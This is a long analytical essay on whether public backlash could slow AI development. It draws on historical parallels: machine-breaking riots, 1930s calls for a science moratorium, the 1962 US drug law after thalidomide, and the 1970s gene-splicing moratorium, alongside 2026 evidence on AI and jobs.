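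The scenario is meant to show every other country behaving believably, but it makes America wise "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's words. It therefore shows what a determined government might do, but offers little evidence that a backlash would produce one. Alexander argues that it was still worth publishing because political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready. If so, a backlash could matter by creating an opportunity to pass a plan that already exists.

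The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. That order would make Congress and American voters more important, so a domestic backlash would lead more directly to regulation.

Even a successful Plan A would be consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of explosive growth. The world economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, far above their 30% threshold, so a rule could delay superintelligence by ten years without preventing the growth they forecast.

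### When the means of restraint run out

A government might also become willing to act only after it has lost the ability. Barnett examines 15 developments that could take that ability away and rates how easily each could be reversed. He considers four reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. A backlash could plausibly change all three. The five he rates almost impossible to reverse are technical, including the release of dangerous models and algorithmic progress. Even if voters replaced a government that refused to act, researchers would still know how to train models more efficiently.

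Barnett's own figures show how much the timing matters. Suppose a model needs 10,000 chips to train today. If algorithmic progress divides that number by three each year, one chip of the same kind would be enough after a little over eight years. If it divides the number by 60 each year, the top of the range he cites, one chip would be enough after just over two years. This calculation ignores better chips, which would shorten both times, and assumes that the smaller run could take as long as the original. Well before one chip is enough, inspectors would have to search for clusters far smaller than the giant data centres that now hold most AI chips.

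Chips are spreading as well, through smuggling and ordinary sales. Most are still in American data centres, but Barnett reports that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Plan A calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. If that country's stock grew tenfold before the two governments reached a deal, 1.5% would be ten times as many chips, and the country would probably need less time.

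Restraint becomes even harder once a dangerous model exists. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained system) take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says no one has found a way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. The same problem arises in "Decentralised mayhem", where protesters fill the streets only after the model has spread across the internet.

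Barnett's argument depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Heninger expects progress to slow during a pause, but until a pause begins, each year of waiting makes a future limit harder to enforce. Barnett therefore recommends measures that governments could take without a crisis, such as requiring new chips to report their location and keeping chip production concentrated among a few producers.

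## Job loss as the trigger, from machine-breaking to AI layoffs

In many forecasts, job losses turn the public against AI. Workers have fought labour-saving machines before, most violently in England. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed the machines that were replacing skilled labour, and some of them killed a factory owner. Parliament responded by protecting the machines. In 1812 it made it a capital crime to break a frame, a machine for knitting stockings or making lace. Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, estimates that about 12,000 soldiers were sent against the Luddites, and the campaign ended with more than a dozen executions.

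### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that machines caused unrest comes from the English countryside. Labourers there spent the winter threshing, or separating grain from its husks, by hand, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent, and more than 3,000 followed across 45 counties, many of them arson attacks. In the second half of that year alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The unrest became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name used to sign threatening letters to farmers.

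Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements and adding those listed in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those that had one.

That gap could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or something else about a parish may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay soil itself gives people no reason to riot, and parishes with a lot of it had been about as peaceful as others before 1830. Yet they had fewer machines and, in 1830–32, fewer riots.

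The size of the effect is less certain. In a simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. The second figure is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so at 6.4 riots per machine the recorded machines would account for more riots than took place. The newspapers probably missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had one advertised. If that rate held elsewhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each machine caused roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

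Machines led to less violence where people had other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept animals. The soil method is too weak to test these smaller groups, so both results are only suggestive. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

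As in 1812, the state sided with the machine owners. Army units ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832. If that research is right, the riots did help to change the law, though on voting rather than on machines.

It is less clear whether the riots delayed the machines. A 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The abstract and conclusions of the 2020 article omit this result, so it is weak evidence. Even if the result holds, it compares places within one country. Inventors may have moved to quieter counties, in which case invention would have slowed much less nationally than locally.

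### A ten-year holiday for science

The machine-breakers attacked equipment that was already in use. The best-known call to stop research came a century later, and it began with a moral concern rather than with jobs. In September 1927, the Bishop of Ripon preached in Leeds, just after the British Association for the Advancement of Science had met there. Time's *At Leeds* reported his suggestion that people might be no less happy if "every physical and chemical laboratory were closed" for ten years. He thought mastery over nature had not helped people to live together, and he wanted scientists to work on that instead. The *New York Times* doubted that he was serious. The physicist Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had worried about trains travelling at 40 miles an hour.

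The Depression made the idea of a research moratorium more popular and tied it to unemployment. Religious and literary critics revived the proposal, and it won more attention than in the 1920s, according to Kevles in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's*. By December 1931 the debate was prominent enough for Science News to run the headline *Depression Does Not Justify Research Work Moratorium*. The critic Stuart Chase said that sound films had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. In 1933 President Hoover's committee on social trends warned of "grave maladjustments" unless social invention sped up or mechanical invention slowed down.

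Machines probably caused only a small part of the unemployment. Amy Sue Bix's history *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000) quotes Meredith Givens's estimate that mechanisation caused at most 10 to 15% of joblessness (passage reproduced by Econlib). Givens blamed the rest on factories that stood idle because they had no orders.

Most of the people who wanted to close laboratories had also not lost work themselves. Clergy and writers led the calls for a moratorium. The unions, which could have organised a mass campaign, had largely given up opposing new machines before the Depression began. The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) reported that unions had learned "the futility of trying to bar out new inventions" and that their leaders now welcomed higher productivity, although craftsmen whose jobs were at risk remained resentful.

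Scientists answered with an argument that AI companies and governments still use. At the British Association's 1934 meeting in Aberdeen, the physicist James Jeans argued that a country that halted scientific progress would soon fall behind in everything else. The economist Josiah Stamp was more sympathetic to a pause, but Time's *Advancement at Aberdeen* presents his complaint as being that discoveries arrived chaotically instead of under conditions society could control. Regulating how fast industry adopted new discoveries could have addressed that complaint without closing laboratories.

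Under the US National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, each industry drew up a code of fair competition, which the President approved. Some codes limited the installation of new machinery. The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935) lists such provisions for alloy casting, American glassware, asphalt shingles and roofing, and air transport, among others. In cotton textiles, officials limited the hours that mills could run their machines, according to *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934).

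These limits applied to deployment. Concern about overproduction may have motivated them more than fear for jobs, since established firms helped write the codes and gained from keeping out new capacity. The Supreme Court struck down the system in May 1935, less than two years after it began, so the codes had little time to affect anything as slow as research.

### Research during the Depression

Research budgets fell, although no government declared a science holiday. Congress cut funding for its scientific agencies by an average of 12.5%, and the Bureau of Standards, which did physics and engineering research, received about 26% less than in 1931. By the summer of 1933 the Bureau had sent home almost half its technical staff. Most of the cuts were ordinary economising in a slump, but Kevles does find some hostility, including from a congressman who saw no reason for the public to subsidise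 work for a few "favored industries".

The public mood had its clearest effect on the Rockefeller Foundation, which had been a major funder of American physics. Its trustees worried that physical science had advanced faster than society could absorb it. In the early 1930s the foundation moved its support to biology and the social sciences, and funded physics and chemistry only where they bore on biological problems. The number of National Research Council fellowships, which it financed, fell to 165 by 1933 and 49 by 1936. The backlash did reach frontier research through its funding, but much of the money went to research in other fields.

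Industrial research, by contrast, grew during the Depression. *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (Mowery, 1995) uses survey data to put the number of scientists and engineers in American manufacturers' research laboratories at 6,320 in 1927, 10,927 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Employment in these laboratories therefore rose by 73% between 1927 and 1933, despite the worst years of the Depression, and by 1940 had reached about two and a half times its 1933 level.

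The surveys behind those figures probably missed a peak in research employment around 1930 and a sharp fall after it. By 1933, General Electric had dismissed about half of its laboratory staff and AT&T almost 40%, yet research employment in electrical machinery was still higher that year than in 1927. Employment then recovered, and by 1940 the industry had more than four times as many researchers as in 1927.

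The growth of industrial research mattered more than the public cuts, because industry paid for about two-thirds of American research and development and the federal government for only 12 to 20%. Mowery attributes much of this growth to stronger patents and to strict antitrust law, which discouraged mergers and so pushed companies to expand by developing new products. If so, hostility to big business increased research in these years by more than hostility to machines reduced it.

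The productivity figures also show no sign of a technological pause. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argues that 1929 to 1941 saw faster technological progress than any comparable period in American history. He bases this on the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Progress might have been faster still without the cuts, and no similar country escaped the Depression to serve as a comparison.

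Fear of machines then faded without any rule to address it. Bix describes how Americans came to see labour-saving machinery as a virtue once war threatened. The fear returned in the early 1960s, when unemployment was high and many people blamed automation. It led to a presidential commission, which recommended income guarantees, help with relocation, education subsidies and government jobs. These measures would have compensated workers without restricting automation. Weinberg notes that unemployment returned to normal fairly quickly and the alarm passed.

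### AI and employment in 2026

The evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI is mixed and mostly concerns the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19% behind that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment.

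The largest estimate comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report presents AI only as a possible cause.

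Causes other than AI are plausible. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, points out that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Rising graduation rates after 2010 may explain much of that. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others helps separate these causes, but not completely, because a surplus of graduates would also affect office jobs most.

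The way jobs disappear may affect the backlash as much as the number lost. The Burning Glass report attributes most of the shortfall to reduced hiring and little of it to layoffs. A farm labourer in 1830 could see the machine that had replaced his winter work and knew who owned it, but a graduate whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether AI, high interest rates or other applicants are to blame. Such losses could grow large without producing the single visible event that usually sets off a backlash.

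### Does a backlash need two more points of unemployment?

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the United States had seen anxiety about AI but no backlash, which it defines as concrete demands for punitive policies. It predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. The threshold comes from voting studies, in which one extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote. Two points of the vote would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential election.

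The essay calls the number arbitrary. The voting studies also cover ordinary recessions, when output falls along with employment. If AI destroyed jobs while the economy boomed, voters might be angrier because they could see others getting rich. Or the government might find it easier to buy them off, as it does in *AI 2027*.

The Swing riots offer some support for a threshold of about this size. Winter unemployment was 7.6% in parishes with threshing machines and 5.5% elsewhere, a difference of 2.1 points, and riots were twice as likely in the parishes with machines. The comparison is loose, because the unemployment figures date from 1834 and cover only about 600 parishes. English labourers were also far poorer than American office workers, and most could not vote. Still, the figures suggest that sudden, local job losses need not be enormous to cause serious unrest.

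Anger can also spread well beyond the people who lose work. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that recessions shift far more votes than the number of newly unemployed people could explain. Later research suggests that people judge the economy by what happens to others like them. An employee with a secure job whose children cannot find their first jobs may therefore vote as though the family had already lost an income to AI.

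Yet a large AI shock might never raise the unemployment rate by two points, so a politician who waited for that threshold could miss much of the damage. The essay cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists generally expected unemployment of about 5%. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they forecast only 6% in 2030 and 2050, though they expected a larger fall in the share of adults working or looking for work. People who stop looking do not count as unemployed.

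The timing of job losses also matters. American actors, car workers and dockworkers have all gone on strike partly over automation, but Weinberg notes that the strikes were too far apart in time to merge into one movement. Protests could again stay separate if AI affects one industry after another over many years. If it affects many industries in a single year, office workers and cashiers from both parties could end up on the same side.

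The essay also defines a backlash narrowly. If protests and local votes count, the backlash of 2026 began while unemployment was still fairly low, partly over other grievances such as electricity bills. Unemployment may be a better guide to when job protection becomes a national demand than to when people start opposing AI.

### Rules about AI and work

In a 2025 Pew study that Weinberg cites, 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Both parties support regulating AI when the questions are broad, but when they are more specific, Democrats are much more willing than Republicans to intervene in the economy.

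State legislatures show the same split. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* draws on a collection of state AI bills passed or proposed in the previous three years and finds that those about work were modest. As of May 2026, no state or federal bill tried to deal with mass job losses. The boldest proposals came from AI companies. The essay also predicts what voters would demand if large job losses occurred.

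| Measure | Who proposed it | Effect on the training of new models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using AI to monitor workers | State legislators, mainly Democrats | None |
| Limits on automated hiring and firing | State legislators, mainly Democrats | None directly; slightly lower sales |
| Data on AI's effects on jobs, workforce planning | State legislators, mainly Republicans | None |
| 32-hour week at full pay, public wealth fund, robot tax | OpenAI | Indirect, through demand and company profits |
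| Wealth funds, help for displaced workers, taxes on computing power | Anthropic | A computing tax would make training dearer |
| Bans on AI in some sectors, workers' consent to automation, action against the largest AI companies | Predicted after large job losses | Lower sales; possible disruption of leading developers |

The tax on computing power would affect frontier research more directly than the other measures already proposed, but its effect would probably be small. If a government taxed all computing power at 50% and AI companies kept their budgets the same, they could buy a third less of it. At Genewein and colleagues' growth rate of 11.25-fold a year, the delay would be ln(1.5) ÷ ln(11.25) years, or about two months. With a 100% tax, it would be about three and a half months. Either delay would happen only once, because growth would continue at its old rate from a lower starting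 point. The delay would be longer if the tax also deterred investors, and shorter if companies raised their budgets to pay it.

Bans on AI in particular sectors could matter more because they would lower expected sales. A ban confined to law or medicine would leave most of the market intact, but bans across much of white-collar work would threaten the sales that are the main reason companies spend so heavily on new models.

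The essay favors rules that start automatically. AI companies would commit in advance to share profits and compensate workers, but the payments would begin only if measured unemployment passed a set level. This would avoid acting on a bad forecast, but it depends on statistics that separate job losses due to AI from other job losses, which nobody can yet do precisely. A scheme that worked would give displaced workers money soon after the losses began, and might weaken the demand for bans that would slow AI down.

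## Thalidomide and the 1962 US drug law

Anger over lost jobs has rarely led to rules on research, but a drug disaster did in 1962, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over how companies test new medicines as well as how they sell them. The drug was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It stopped the fetus's long bones from growing, so some babies were born with hands attached directly to their shoulders. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States.

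### How a stalled bill became law

A 1938 law required American companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a Cincinnati company applied to sell thalidomide, which was already on the market in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical data, and sent the application back. The company pressed her to approve it and complained to her superiors, who supported her. In 1961, after a report in a British journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year doctors in Germany and Australia traced birth defects to thalidomide, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application.

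Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. A former drug company executive then testified that some products did not work, so Kefauver's 1961 bill combined measures on price with more FDA control over testing. The bill struggled in Congress. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

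The birth defects rescued the bill only after the press took up the story. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, described them to Congress in the spring of 1962, but newspapers showed little interest. Kefauver and his staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The front-page article appeared in July, and other newspapers quickly followed. The House passed the final bill 347 to 0, according to the congressional vote database Voteview, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

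Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the national shock over thalidomide and gave little credit to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The shock explains the unanimous votes, but Congress could act within three months because Kefauver had already spent years on a bill. The public also learned of the danger when it did because his staff wanted the bill to pass. In 1938, Congress had also passed long-delayed reforms after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed people. Both cases support Scott Alexander's point about having a plan ready before a crisis.

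The crisis also changed Kefauver's bill. Before passing it, Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Those provisions were much of what Kefauver had originally wanted.

### A rule that did not match the harm

The most important new requirement was proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history and biology, describes it as a very effective sedative that also relieved nausea. It was unsafe, and Kelsey had kept it off the US market under the existing safety rule. The foreword to Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) calls Congress's response "largely a non sequitur".

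Some critics doubt that the new law would have stopped thalidomide. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute (2024), quote two drug researchers who thought the drug could still have reached the American market. One reason is that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals (*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, 2026). The argument is speculative, because Kelsey had asked specifically about pregnancy and might not have accepted rodent tests as an answer.

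Other parts of the law were much better suited to the harm thalidomide had done. While its application was pending, the company had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called an investigation. They gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. About 10 of the 17 American cases came from this supposed research, and the rest came from pills that parents had brought from abroad. The new law required animal tests before human ones, closer supervision of trials and, in most cases, the patient's consent. It was therefore mainly the effectiveness requirement that didn't address the harm, and critics blame that requirement for much of the later delay.

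### How the permission gate worked

The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, regulated new drugs at two stages. At the first stage, before testing a drug on people, a company had to send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the human trials. Human testing could begin 30 days later unless the FDA stopped it.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to get the FDA's express approval before selling a new drug. They also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which in practice came to mean large trials that assign patients to treatments at random. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. Before 1962, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA missed its deadline, but under the new law the drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

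The average time to approve a new drug rose from 7 months before the law to 27 months from 1967 onward, according to the admittedly crude data in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Congress had not ordered slower reviews. Grabowski suggests that officials had good reason to be cautious, because they would be blamed for approving a harmful drug, while the patients who suffered from a delay were much harder to see. An approval process that Congress creates after a scandal may therefore become stricter long after the public has lost interest.

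These controls affected development itself because human trials are part of the research. A chemist can make a compound and test it on animals, but nobody knows whether it treats a human disease until people take it. Regulating trials therefore regulates how drugs improve, much as requiring approval before training would regulate how AI models improve. Trials also became riskier for companies. In the 1950s about one in three compounds that entered clinical tests became a product, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

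### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to measure the law's downsides. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound has never been sold before. About 40 a year reached the American market before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards.

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law by assuming that companies develop more drugs when demand for medicine grows. He used the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors to explain the supply of new drugs between 1948 and 1962, with a lag, and extended the pattern past 1962. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the FDA, reports that his model predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

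He also looked for benefits. If the law had improved the average new drug, drugs launched after 1962 should have won customers from older ones faster than earlier new drugs had. He found little sign of this. He put the law's net cost at $300–400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976).

The weakness of this method is that any other cause of the fall in new drugs after 1962 is counted as an effect of the law. The decline may already have begun. *Lost medicines* (2018), which examined more than 1,600 medicines from before the law, describes an industry that was already starting to contract. Peltzman's counts do not show this, since the yearly average rose from 39 new drugs in the early 1950s to 44 in 1959–62 before dropping to 17. But an imprecise estimate by Grabowski and colleagues suggests that the number of new drugs per dollar of research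 was probably falling by about 10% a year in the late 1950s. Companies had been maintaining their output by spending more, and they might not have been able to keep doing so.

The drugs lost after the 1962 law seem to have included important ones, although the FDA's first defence was that they were no great loss. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the flow of truly important drugs had been stable for 22 years, but most academic lists of important drugs show a decline. The number of new drugs fell by 67% between 1957–61 and 1967–71, and their share of all prescription drug sales fell by 73%, from 20% to 5.5%. If only minor drugs had vanished, the share of sales should have fallen much less than the number. Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, since a well-advertised drug could sell without working, but expert ratings that Peltzman collected classed fewer than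 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law.

Schmidt's stronger argument was that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and West Germany, which suggested that researchers everywhere had used up the easy discoveries. The economist Stanley Lebergott had another explanation, that thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. He thought there would have been fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". If he was right, the backlash itself would have caused part of the slowdown even without any new rule.

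### The comparison with Britain

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate the law's effect from these other causes. British companies had access to the same science, and British doctors had more reason to fear new drugs because thalidomide had been on sale there. In 1963 Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories produced per million dollars of research spending five years earlier.

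| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If everything except the law affected both countries equally, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9 ÷ 2.8), meaning it roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. More detailed versions of the calculation, using American data back to the early 1950s, gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3.

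The 1970s figures offer some further support. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its productivity fell faster than America's.

The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good or bad year could distort it. Most of the other known problems make the estimate too low. British companies wanted to sell in America, so the American law probably raised their costs too. The method counts any resulting loss, along with the effects of Britain's own 1963 rules, as part of the general decline.

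This estimate can be compared roughly with Peltzman's. If the law multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, the same research budget would have produced 29 to 37 drugs a year without it, instead of 16. The higher cost would then account for 13 to 21 of Peltzman's 25 missing drugs. The true number could be higher, because companies might have spent more on research if new drugs had been cheaper.

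Later economists have mostly accepted that the law had a substantial effect but not that it caused the whole decline. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, conclude that regulation certainly raised the cost of developing drugs, though by an uncertain amount. They add that Peltzman may have overstated the law's costs and understated its benefits. The cost per approved drug also kept rising, from $138 million in the 1970s to $802 million in the 1990s, without any major change in the formal rules, so something other than the 1962 law must explain much of that increase.

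### Discovery or delivery?

The law clearly made new drugs take longer to reach patients. The average time from first spending on a drug to its US launch rose from about two and a half years in the mid-1950s to about eight in the early 1970s. American companies increasingly launched their drugs abroad first. They also built factories overseas, because the law did not let them export drugs that the FDA had not approved.

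Many drugs must never have reached the market, because the yearly number of new drugs was still falling in 1967–71. If every drug had only arrived five years late, the number would have dipped and then returned to its old level by then.

Most of those drugs may have been lost during trials. When one compound in three succeeded, about 120 had to enter human testing each year to produce 40 new drugs. At a success rate of one in ten, 160 would have to enter to produce 16. These rates are rough, but they suggest that laboratories were still supplying at least as many candidates as before. Total research spending also kept rising. The comparison with Britain cannot show whether the missing drugs failed in trials or were never discovered, because it includes only drugs that reached the market.

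Still, the law probably also prevented some discoveries. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues (1978) point out in *Pharmaceutical Innovation* that many drugs came from chance observations, a route that regulation was especially likely to obstruct. For example, a doctor might notice that a drug for one illness relieves another. Stricter control of experimental drugs left fewer opportunities for such observations.

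Public pressure later helped to speed up drug reviews. During the AIDS epidemic, public and congressional concern shifted towards getting new drugs to patients sooner, and a law in the early 1990s let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Between 1993 and 2003, the median review time for high-priority drugs fell from 14.9 months to 6.7. By then the United States no longer lagged behind Europe in launching major drugs. But the number of new drugs approved each year stayed fairly flat between 1980 and 2011 while research spending climbed, so faster reviews led to no obvious catch-up in the number of new drugs.

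## Moratoriums on gene splicing and on risky virus research

The 1962 drug law required permission for human trials but did not ban any line of research. Biologists went further in 1974 and stopped some of their own gene-splicing experiments. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms and puts it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Virologists called a similar halt in 2012, and the US government has since twice suspended funding for experiments that could make germs more dangerous.

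### The scientists' own halt

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer genes through the population and urged Berg to stop the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz dropped the experiment.

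By October 1973 three other Californian scientists, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and John Morrow, had shown that bacteria could copy frog DNA. Bacteria now seemed able to copy many other genes, including dangerous ones. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria drug-resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Other work with animal DNA could go on, but they wrote that it should "not be undertaken lightly".

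The halt held, and Cook-Deegan reports no known violations in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. Scientists were worried, and the list of forbidden experiments was short. The halt also did not restrict the commercial side of the field. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, and in November 1974 Stanford applied to patent the basic method they had developed.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide how the work could resume. The organisers kept the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of gene splicing off the agenda to focus on laboratory safety. The scientists ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be, asked for stricter containment of the riskier ones and ruled out a few altogether. On the day the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH),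 the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules, and the general halt ended after seven months.

NIH issued formal guidelines in the summer of 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was close to an ordinary laboratory, to P4, where researchers changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out. The guidelines bound only scientists with federal grants. Companies could legally ignore them, though Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily.

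### Public alarm in Cambridge and Washington

Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory turned a debate among scientists into a public fight. In June and July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings before overflowing audiences. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by four months.

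A board of local citizens meanwhile heard 75 hours of testimony. It concluded unanimously that the research was safe under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, still wanted a complete ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes the February 1977 meeting at which that proposal failed and the board's recommendations became law. Vellucci also voted for them. The board, which had studied the evidence longest, was less alarmed than the council had been, though this is only one case.

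By then several other local governments had imposed moratoriums, and in March 1977 protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, singing "We shall not be cloned". Many of them cared less about escaping bacteria than about the engineering of human beings and the profits companies might make, so better laboratory safety could not satisfy them. Participants at Asilomar had avoided discussing human engineering and had barely touched on profits. The controversy also took up scientists' time, and by 1977 Berg had hardly any left for research, according to the history magazine Distillations.

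Congress had two bills before it that March, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but none became law. Cook-Deegan recalls that people assumed a law would pass and argued only about its contents. The main bills would have extended NIH's guidelines to private companies, and Harvard was willing to accept that if the federal law also overrode stricter local rules. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted cities to keep the power to set their own rules. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* describes intense university lobbying over the clause on local rules, and says Kennedy seemed ready to abandon a Senate bill he had sponsored.

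Without a statute, NIH could relax its rules whenever it chose, and it began to do so in late 1978. One reason was the discovery that genes in higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria apparently could not process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in bacteria. European scientists had also tested one of the feared combinations in high containment and concluded that NIH's approach was "just madness", as one of them recalls in an account published by the European Molecular Biology Organization.

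Some critics thought NIH was trying to soften its standards before Congress could write them into law, which NIH denied. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that NIH had no programme to measure how dangerous the experiments were. NIH kept relaxing the standards anyway. Fredrickson, its director at the time, later titled his memoir's chapter on 1979 to 1981 "Winding Down".

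### The race to clone human insulin

A major goal of early gene splicing was to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which could then supply diabetics cheaply and almost without limit. Three American teams competed to make such bacteria. The rules affected each team differently, so comparing their progress gives a rough idea of how much the restrictions delayed the work.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took the early lead. By 2 March 1977 Axel Ullrich had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first gene cloned from a mammal. He had used a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. The team had known about the problem since 4 February and carried on. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a different plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. The team finished about three weeks later, so the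 rule delayed it by roughly ten weeks.

Some people suspected that three weeks was too short, and that the team had not done the published experiment as described. If they were right, the true delay was even shorter. The rule did not improve safety in this case either, because the replacement plasmid was less safe than the original.

Harvard researchers complained that the city's moratorium had let the Californians make a discovery they could have pursued themselves. They then had to wait much longer for a building. Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race* that Harvard's P3 laboratory opened on 31 October 1978, twenty months after the moratorium ended. Walter Gilbert's team had spent the previous year in MIT's laboratory, where in July 1978 it got bacteria to produce rat proinsulin, the molecule from which the body makes insulin.

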